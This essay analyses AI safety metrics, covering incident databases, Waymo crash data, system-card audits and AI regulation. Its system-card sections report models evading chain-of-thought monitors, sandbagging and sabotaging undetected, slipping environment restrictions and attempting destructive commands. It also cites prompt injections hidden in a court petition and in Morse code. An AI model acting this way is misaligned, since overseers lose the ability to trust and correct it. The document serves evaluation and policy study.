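The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 and collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, mostly from news reports that people submit. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1618. At least 15 of them concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports about an election there and worked backward through the local news. He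 warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* searches the news automatically. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, 12 times the number of incidents the AI Incident Database had recorded by July. Part of the difference comes from what each database counts. The OECD includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm, so Bill Gates's warning to Congress about AI has an entry. A romance scam in Taiwan counts as an incident even though bank staff and police stopped it before the victim lost money. Two entries dated December 4 describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

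Trends in these counts are just as hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use, because neither accounts for how much people use it.

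Some harms are also far more likely than others to enter a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to be included. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize that AI was involved, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of being included. With a 50% chance at each filter, that falls to 1.6%, so the counts for two equally common harms could differ 34-fold.

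Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report. A regulator who set priorities by the number of entries would neglect those harms even if they were common.

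The databases are also a poor basis for ranking companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, but also that these databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), companies with well-developed disclosure programs become more visible, while safeguards that work seldom get reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that the counts companies disclose depend partly on how much they invest in detection. A buyer who chooses the company with the fewest incidents might therefore be choosing the one that puts the least effort into detecting them.

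The databases are much better for finding new kinds of failure, because one credible case can be enough. Among the incidents Atherton lists, someone reportedly hid instructions to an AI system in a petition to a Brazilian labor court, and someone else used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. A company whose agent reads documents from strangers can test it against both attacks the same day, without knowing how common they are. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI misbehavior in posts on the social network X, concludes that the true rate of misbehavior is impossible to determine without developers' internal monitoring data.

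### Compliance data used as evaluation

Regulators also collect operating data, which others use for comparisons it can't support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars as an example. Companies testing them in California have had to report disengagements, which include occasions when a safety driver takes over from the car. The latest figures, announced in the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

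Disengagements per mile are a poor way to rank companies. A company that tests on steep, crowded streets will probably have more disengagements per mile than one that tests in quiet suburbs. A company could also improve its rank by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) doesn't present the disengagement reports as a comparison between companies.

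Crash reports have similar problems. According to a California State Assembly paper, driverless-car companies reported 927 crashes to the federal road-safety agency in 12 months. They have to report even minor contact, whereas most data on human drivers comes from the police. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. It estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to the 927, only about 200 would belong in a comparison with police data. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

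Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making such a comparison first write an "evaluation contract." It states what ability is being compared, how many opportunities there were to fail and under what conditions, how people recorded the failures, and who controlled the data and chose the comparison. Two chatbot companies comparing incidents would have to agree on what counts as an incident, publish their numbers of sessions, and describe their users and how they look for incidents.

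This is a position paper with no new data, and Lin and colleagues say the contract's use beyond driving needs more study. They also acknowledge that the company with the best data usually has an interest in the result, and that the contract can't change this. Outside audits and independent replication can help if the company gives the auditors both its incident and exposure data.

### Texas City and the injury rate

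In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180 after workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving personal-injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its US refineries. Personal injuries include falls and cuts, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control. Better gloves and handrails reduce the injury rate without fixing a faulty gauge on a tower.

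An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a fall in offensive replies as evidence that its agents are unlikely to break out of a sandbox. Offensive replies and sandbox escapes have largely different causes.

Injury rates are also very noisy. US companies commonly report the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, which is about what 100 full-time employees do in a year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction organizations and found that 96% to 98% of the variation in this rate was random, and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths. Deaths are rare, so the study could have missed a weak association, but it gives managers no basis for treating a falling injury rate as proof that fewer workers will die.

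The injury rate is unstable when it is based on few hours of work. A company with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but chance could easily explain the difference. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours of work to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

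A single AI developer may have just as few serious incidents. If a company records seven in one quarter and 12 in the next, with the same amount of use, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. In the chatbot example, the rise from 20 reports to 60 is far too big to be chance, yet the true rate fell. So even after ruling out chance, a company still has to account for exposure and reporting.

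### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. It adjusts the human figure for the areas where its cars drive most and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

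The independent IIHS study also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35% in that city. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is 90%, but it counts injury crashes, while IIHS counted crashes serious enough for a police report. The studies also cover different periods and use different human benchmarks. Both figures could be right, and a city mainly concerned about injuries should give more weight to Waymo's.

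Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it recorded none in either city, but the two results aren't equally strong. By the rule of three, the true rate in Los Angeles, where Waymo drove 67 million miles, could be as high as about 0.045 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, where it drove 8.6 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22.

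On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents that Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

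The 82% figure and the ban are consistent because they concern different decisions. The crash comparison would help a city council decide whether to let Waymo carry more passengers on ordinary streets. It excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare. It also combines years of driving on different software versions, so a new fault in one situation might barely change the total. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough," which the company decides through a separate process before releasing new software.

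The DMV had to decide whether Waymo had fixed a known problem. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* from Roads & Bridges reports that the company had already suspended freeway service and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones. After Waymo resumed service, three more cars drove into a closure, which gave the DMV good evidence, even without a crash rate, that the fix was inadequate.

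Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," and the number of closures its cars handled correctly is relevant to that claim. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes the company as saying its vehicles pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Dividing the 13 earlier incidents by a month of those passages would give a rate of about one in 23,000. But the total includes construction zones of every kind, and most may have been on city streets where a lane was still open. The rate should be based on the number of closed freeway work zones the cars encountered, which could be far smaller.

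Because of the ban, some passengers will ride with human drivers instead, who may crash more often. Nobody has published the freeway data needed to compare that harm with the danger to road workers. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV could make this condition easier to judge by saying how reliable the cars must be. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. It could run many of them in simulation or with a specialist behind the wheel, but it would then have to show that those trials predict what happens on the road.

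### Leading indicators

Crashes, injuries and incident reports are lagging indicators, which measure harm after it happens. Leading indicators measure things that are supposed to come before harm, such as how often a car enters a closed work zone or how many safety valves are overdue for inspection. They can give a warning while there is still time to act, and they often produce more data because the events they measure are more common.

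After finding so much noise in injury rates, Hallowell and colleagues recommended frequent measurements of the safety system itself. In one method, the high-energy control assessment, observers look for hazards with enough energy to kill someone, such as work at height, and check whether effective protection is in place. ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026) presents this as a more proactive way to manage safety, and the INGAA Foundation (2024), a pipeline industry body, has added it to its guidance.

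Researchers still need evidence that a leading indicator predicts the harm people care about. Hallowell and colleagues note that they had used the recordable injury rate to validate leading indicators in earlier work. If that rate is mostly noise and has no clear association with deaths, an indicator that predicted it may be little help in preventing deaths. Researchers should validate an indicator against the serious outcome where they can. Where that outcome is too rare, they can at least test each step that is supposed to lead to it.

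For AI agents, near misses are a promising place to start. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that a safeguard catches before they take effect, so that a company can measure how often a system fails separately from how often a failure causes harm. Suppose an agent attempts 500 destructive commands in a month, and a filter blocks 495. The next month, doing the same amount of work, it attempts 1,000 and the filter blocks 995. Five commands get through each month, so the incident count stays the same even though the agent's rate of destructive attempts has doubled. A manager who saw only the incident count might give the agent more permissions when she should be removing some.

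The number of blocked commands can rise because the filter has improved, so a company should plant the same test commands every month to check how many the filter catches. Near-miss counts that depend on staff reports need a different safeguard, because staff who fear blame may record near misses falsely, as some at AXA reportedly did. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, while AI in healthcare and content moderation has less standardized equivalents. Rewarding teams for having fewer near misses gives them a reason to stop reporting them, so it would be better to reward teams for fixing the causes quickly.

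## Auditing and redesigning a lab's safety report

A system card puts refusal rates, capability scores and operating data in one document, so it is a good place to count how many of a company's numbers are linked to a decision. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Both companies have released newer models since.

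### Twelve metrics from two cards

The table covers six metrics from each card. "Decision" means whether the company says what choice the result informs, and "threshold" means whether it gives a value or condition that would change that choice. "Uncertainty" means a margin of error or something similar. "Exposure" means how often the situation arises in real use. "Response" means what the company did because of the result, which may be to keep a safeguard it already had.

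For Anthropic, the coding covers the card's executive summary. For OpenAI, it covers the opening summary and, for four of the six metrics, the passage that presents the result. A "no" means the information isn't in those places, though it may appear later in the card.

| Metric | Decision | Threshold | Uncertainty | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | | | | | |
| Safe answers to hard prompts | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
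| Refusals of cyberattack jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in outside material | No | No | No | No | No |
| Misbehavior flags in simulated coding work | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Evading monitors when told to | No | No | No | No | Partly: still investigating |
| Hands-on knowledge of biological threats | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes: treated the model as High |
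| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | | | |
| Ability to help develop novel weapons | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes: kept expanded biology safeguards |
| AI's effect on the pace of research | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: judged it below the threshold |
| Cyberattack ability | Yes | No | No | No | Yes: widened the margin against jailbreaks |
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | No | No | No | No | No |
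| Refusals of malicious coding requests | No | No | No | No | No |
| Election integrity | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Total "yes"** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total "partly"** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The "partly" entries were judgment calls. For example, OpenAI tests answers to hard prompts without its outer safeguards to ensure that the model "meets our safety bar," but doesn't say what that bar is. Anthropic describes its threshold for novel weapons in words, so a reader knows what it means but not which test results would cross it. Even if every "partly" were counted as a "yes," no column would reach six out of 12.

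Only OpenAI's biology test and Anthropic's measure of how much AI speeds up its research are tied to a decision and have a threshold. Both companies also name who decides, so these two metrics pass the three-part test. They pass narrowly, because OpenAI's rule for combining its biology tests is unclear and Anthropic's threshold is hard to apply.

The two metrics that account for exposure both describe work inside the companies. OpenAI reran more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's research measure concerns its own pace of development. None of the other ten metrics includes an estimate of how often the public would encounter the problem it measures.

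Twelve hand-picked metrics are too few for a reliable percentage. Even in a random sample, two out of 12 would be consistent with a true share from about 5% to 45%. The table is also a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a company may reasonably leave margins of error out of a summary. Anthropic gave one for Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate in the body of that card.

### Poor results and what followed

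Some bad results did lead to changes. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessors on every cybersecurity test in the card, and temporarily made its filters more cautious while it worked on their false alarms. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests its two newest models refuse, after seeing that they had become easier to jailbreak. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly and notes that the change only partly fixed the problem.

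In each of these cases, a reader can connect a finding to something the company did, even though nobody had published a threshold. Requiring a threshold for every number would be too strict a test of whether a company takes its results seriously.

Other bad results have no visible consequence. OpenAI watches for misbehavior partly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously and was investigating. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading the monitors in some tests. OpenAI released both models, and a reader can't tell how much worse the result would have to be for OpenAI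 to hold a model back.

The same question applies to GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI offers to paying ChatGPT users. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that, in a test of whether models respect warnings, GPT-6 Sol got around the restrictions in its environment 28% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 34%. OpenAI concluded from its full set of tests that GPT-6 Sol met its alignment standard. It also cautioned that the test left out its outer controls and that models sometimes mistook the obstacles for an attack. Both caveats are good reasons not to panic about the 28% result, but they would apply equally if the result were 50%.

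### Metrics that block, guide or diagnose

A company doesn't need a launch threshold for every number in a card. In November 2026, Chou and colleagues distinguished several purposes a metric can serve in experiments on digital products.

Some metrics can block a launch. Chou and colleagues call these guardrails and point out that a rare but damaging failure may be reason enough to stop a launch even when average quality has improved. New versions of Astra must pass alignment tests before wide internal use, so those tests are guardrails.

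Other metrics guide development. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluation shows that a coding agent is weak at one kind of debugging. Developers can start fixing the weakness at once, but whether it should also delay the release depends on how often users would encounter it and how much damage it would do. OpenAI's hard prompts, drawn from its models' past failures, also serve this purpose.

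The remaining metrics help people find out why something happened. An experimenter checks whether a change reached users as intended, whether it affected the step it was supposed to affect, and whether the final outcome improved. Anthropic could use this approach for requests about illegal drugs, where Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5. If it added training examples and the number of harmful answers didn't fall, it could measure how often the model recognizes a drug request and how often it leaves out the practical details. If recognition is already at 98%, more examples of drug requests probably won't help. Chou and colleagues warn that even when two such measures move together, one may not be causing the other.

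One test can serve more than one of these purposes. The total number of serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding work could be a reason to block a release, and sorting the same flags by type would help an engineer decide what to fix.

These categories came from a roundtable of practitioners and academics, which did not compare companies that use them with companies that don't. The participants disagreed about how to keep the number of metrics manageable. Some wanted better tools for running and inspecting large numbers of evaluations, and others wanted to judge each metric by its connection to long-term goals such as keeping customers and earning revenue. The second approach would be a poor way to choose safety metrics, because a test that protects people who have never used the product does nothing for customer retention and would be among the first dropped.

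### A replacement entry

A metric that can block a launch needs a fuller entry than a row in a results table. The example below covers Astra's resistance to hidden instructions, a metric that got a "no" in every column. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apart from these two percentages, the example is invented.

Suppose OpenAI is deciding whether its always-on agents, called dots, may send messages without asking the user first. Dots run on Astra. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page to make a dot send a harmful message.

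| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Can block a launch |
| Decision | Whether dots may send messages without asking first |
| Decision-maker | The head of agent products; the head of safety can veto a launch |
| Question | How many tasks a month would attackers take over? |
| Measure | Share of attacks that succeed × number of attacks that dots meet in a month |
| Uncertainty | 95% upper bound on the share; high estimate of the number of attacks |
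| Criterion, set on August 10, before testing | At most 20 tasks a month, using both high figures |
| Result | 42 of 20,000 attacks succeeded (0.21%, upper bound 0.26%). Dots would meet about 2,000 attacks a month, or 5,000 at most. That makes about four tasks taken over, or 13 at most |
| Action taken | Allow messages; keep asking before payments; count attacks weekly and withdraw permission if they pass 7,500 a month |
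| Retirement date | March 1, 2027, or earlier if fewer than ten attacks succeed against a new model |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 2,000 attacks would have caused about 75 takeovers a month, far above the limit. The improvement from 96.23% to 99.79% would therefore have changed the decision, though nobody could have known that from the percentages alone.

The entry also makes it easier to see that the number of attacks is the weakest figure. More testing could narrow the gap between 0.21% and 0.26%, but the number of attacks might be wrong by a factor of two or three, and it will probably rise once attackers learn that dots can act unasked. OpenAI would get more from a better count of real attacks than from another 20,000 simulated ones. It should also state beside the result that the simulated attacks came from an automated attacker and that people may find tricks it didn't try.

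The date on the criterion shows that the limit was set before the result. If OpenAI abandons a test or gets an unclear result, it should leave the entry in the card and explain why. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping such records because otherwise an organization tends to remember its successes and most memorable failures. OpenAI already does something similar in the change log at the top of the Astra card. Six days after publication, it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded, and noted in the log that this was to reduce confusion.

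Filling in the form would waste time for most metrics. Chou and colleagues mention a compromise in which staff supply a little structure and get some automation in return. At an AI company, an engineer could enter the decision and the criterion, and software could calculate how many test prompts are needed and fill in the result.

### Numbers with no decision yet

The audit could give a company an excuse to publish less. If the company deleted the seven metrics with no stated decision, its card would score much better, but readers would lose a lot because some of those numbers have other uses.

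Readers can use safety reports to follow trends. Mowshowitz could point out that OpenAI's models were becoming more aware of being tested because OpenAI had reported on this for two releases in a row. He concludes that future versions will always know they are being tested unless the company changes course. That is a lot to infer from two releases, but the trend gives outsiders a reason to ask OpenAI to report on it for the third. Trends can also mislead. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz reads this as losing ground because he expects models to get better at looking good on tests and the challenge of alignment to grow.

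Publication also helps outsiders hold a company to account. In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low." In September, in its card for Opus 5.5, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low." The summaries don't tie either rating to an action, but a journalist or regulator who notices the difference can ask what happened in between.

Researchers also need published numbers, often in more detail than a card contains. Stewart and colleagues, for example, needed the result for every item to run their checks on HarmBench. By releasing item-level results for a test it no longer cares about, a company may help someone discover a flaw in one that still matters to it.

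The hardest decisions to plan for are those nobody has thought of. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI runs it because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate." No sensible threshold exists for that yet, but a lab that waits for one before testing will have no earlier results to compare with when the threshold is needed.

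OpenAI calls the test "exploratory," so readers shouldn't rely on it. The label matters even more for Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes. In this test, a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each prediction were scored as right or wrong and a model got 15 right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%. That result could justify a follow-up study, but it is far too uncertain to justify or stop a launch.

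Rerunning an old test can be worthwhile even if it rarely exposes a problem. Suppose a test costs $2,000 to rerun for each release, and each time there is a 1% chance that the trend will expose a problem that would otherwise cost $500,000. The expected benefit is $5,000 per release, so the company should keep running the test. If the test cost $20,000 per release, it would not be worth running.

The main drawback for readers is clutter. Chou and colleagues note that each new evaluation makes it harder to interpret the results as a whole, and a company can hide a bad number among a hundred harmless ones. It can also publish a trend only while it looks good. Companies could address the clutter by moving these numbers to a data appendix, and the selective reporting by promising to publish each number for a fixed period, such as two years, whatever the results.

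### What a published threshold gives away

The most familiar reason for companies to keep their thresholds private is to prevent gaming. Secrecy protects against this less than it seems to, because the people best placed to train a model to pass a particular test work for the company and already know the threshold.

A newer worry is that the model itself might underperform on purpose. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model might learn that a score of 80% on a biology test brings tighter restrictions. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform, it did so without its monitors noticing. This is evidence of ability, not of intent, but it is still a good reason to keep the exact cutoff for a few dangerous abilities out of public documents until the test is over.

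The security risk of publishing a threshold depends on what it describes. The score at which OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology is of almost no use to an attacker, but a rule that a filter may miss 15% of a certain kind of attack would help one decide where to try and roughly how many attempts to make. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions, so at least one company already has to decide what to withhold from such reports.

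The legal risk of publishing a limit is harder to judge. By publishing a limit of 20 hijacked tasks a month, a company admits that it expects some. A victim's lawyer would quote that limit, and would also quote the actual rate if the company launched at 22. Executives might respond by setting limits too loose to miss or wording them vaguely enough to fit any result. But a court may be able to order the company to disclose an internal limit anyway, and a company that set a reasonable limit and kept to it would have a better defense than one with no limit. I think this risk is a stronger reason to word the limit carefully than to keep it unpublished.

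A company can commit to a threshold without revealing it. Before testing, it publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the document containing the threshold. After the decision, it releases the document. Anyone can run the same program on it, and if even one digit has changed, the strings won't match. The company should publish only one hash per test, because otherwise it could prepare several documents and later release the most convenient one. If a threshold would help attackers even after the launch, an outside auditor could hold the document instead.

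### What to drop, keep and add

Few numbers should be cut from the report entirely. The best candidates for removal are scores on saturated tests. Engineers can keep running those tests and report a score only if it falls.

Most of the 12 metrics should stay, with a label. Safe answers to hard prompts, refusals of jailbreaks, harmless answers, refusals of malicious coding requests and election integrity can all be labeled "development," with a sentence on what the company is working on in response. Anthropic's Risk Report already divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so Anthropic could label its alignment results simply by putting the number of the relevant claim beside each one.

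Metrics that could stop a launch should get full entries. In these two cards, those are the measures of biological and cyberattack ability, AI's effect on research, monitor evasion, and, for any product that can act without asking, hidden instructions. Monitor evasion most urgently needs a full entry, since its results have worsened and OpenAI has published no limit for it. The entries should mainly add thresholds, estimates of exposure, and the counts behind each percentage.

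The paperwork would be manageable. Anthropic announced its newest models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, less than 16 weeks after releasing Opus 5, and released two other models in between. Suppose each card has five full entries, which take 40 hours each to write the first time and eight hours each to update, and 100 labels, which take ten minutes each. Four cards would take just under 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. These figures are guesses, but the total would have to be ten times larger to matter to a company of Anthropic's size.

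Collecting the missing data would cost more, because a company would have to search real traffic for hidden instructions and have people check the results. It can pay for part of this by skipping tests that can't affect a decision. Anthropic sometimes does this already. It may leave out expensive studies of how much a model helps people when the model is no more capable than earlier ones, because the studies are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

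The biggest burden would come from failing to meet a limit. If hidden instructions had produced 25 takeovers a month instead of 13, OpenAI would have had to either keep requiring dots to ask for permission while a competitor's agents did not, or publicly explain why it had changed its mind.

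## Writing metrics into policy

A company that exceeds its own limit can change the limit. A law can prevent this, but only if it specifies a decision, a measure and a consequence. Most current rules on advanced AI let the developer choose the measure, and some set clearer penalties for a missing report than for a bad result.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This count is a crude guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. But it is easy to obtain and still informs a clear decision, because the Act specifies the value above which the extra duties are presumed to apply.

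In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set risk acceptance criteria, which state how they will decide whether a severe risk is low enough. For each such risk, they define measurable tiers, mostly based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and they allow a safety margin. A company that can't conclude that the risks are acceptable agrees not to go ahead with the model until it has reduced them.

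This is similar to the launch manager's rule for her chatbot, except that the company chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results. The company sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can fine the company, demand safeguards or order it to withdraw a model. Neither the Act nor the code specifies what test result would lead the Commission to take any of these steps.

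The code is stricter about the quality of the evidence. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company relying on an old public benchmark would struggle to show external validity, which means that a result holds outside the test.

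Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, rights or property. No particular number of reports triggers an action, but a single report can justify an investigation.

The duties for these large models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

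### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they review assessment results when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

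That last provision could discourage companies from publishing numerical thresholds. If a company promises not to release any model scoring above 40% on a named test, it breaks its promise by releasing one that scores 41%. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to promise only to weigh all the evidence, since it could hardly break that promise. The state could respond by treating a threshold as missing if an outsider couldn't tell whether a model had crossed it, though a court might disagree.

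Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts as an incident if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so the law wouldn't cover OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors when pushed to. That is reasonable, because having to report every such result as an incident would discourage companies from running the tests.

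New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature originally passed a version that barred developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with disclosure duties. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the ban would at least have made permission to deploy a model depend on how dangerous deploying it was.

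### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

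The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those the companies have since accepted. By December 31, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

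The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor's confirmation that a company meets its standard means little if the standard requires only that filters exist. It would mean more if the standard required filters to catch at least 95% of a specified kind of attack, and required the company to withdraw the affected feature when they don't. So the accord's value depends largely on what standards the companies write by the end of January and whether they make them public.

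Some auditors want rules for themselves too. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful ones. Both writers' firms could profit from stricter rules, but their concern is sensible when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

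Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but had not disclosed the document or its metrics. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the decision the tests are meant to inform.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some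 harms. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest about the decision to be made, since it would require approval before an advanced model's release. The regulator would still have to specify what evidence was enough for approval, or developers would face the same vagueness that readers now find in system cards.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Decision | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
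| EU Act and code | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Whether to go ahead with a model | Tiers that the developer defines | Developer holds the model back; Commission can fine or restrict |
| California | In force | Whether to deploy | Thresholds that the developer defines | Fine for not publishing or not following the framework |
| New York | Due January 1, 2027 | Whether to deploy | Thresholds that the developer defines | Fine, as in California |
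| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadline December 31 | Not stated | Standards due January 31 | None in law |
| Bills in Congress | Not law | Whether the government blocks a model | Evaluations to be set up | Government can block the model |

### NIST's drafts

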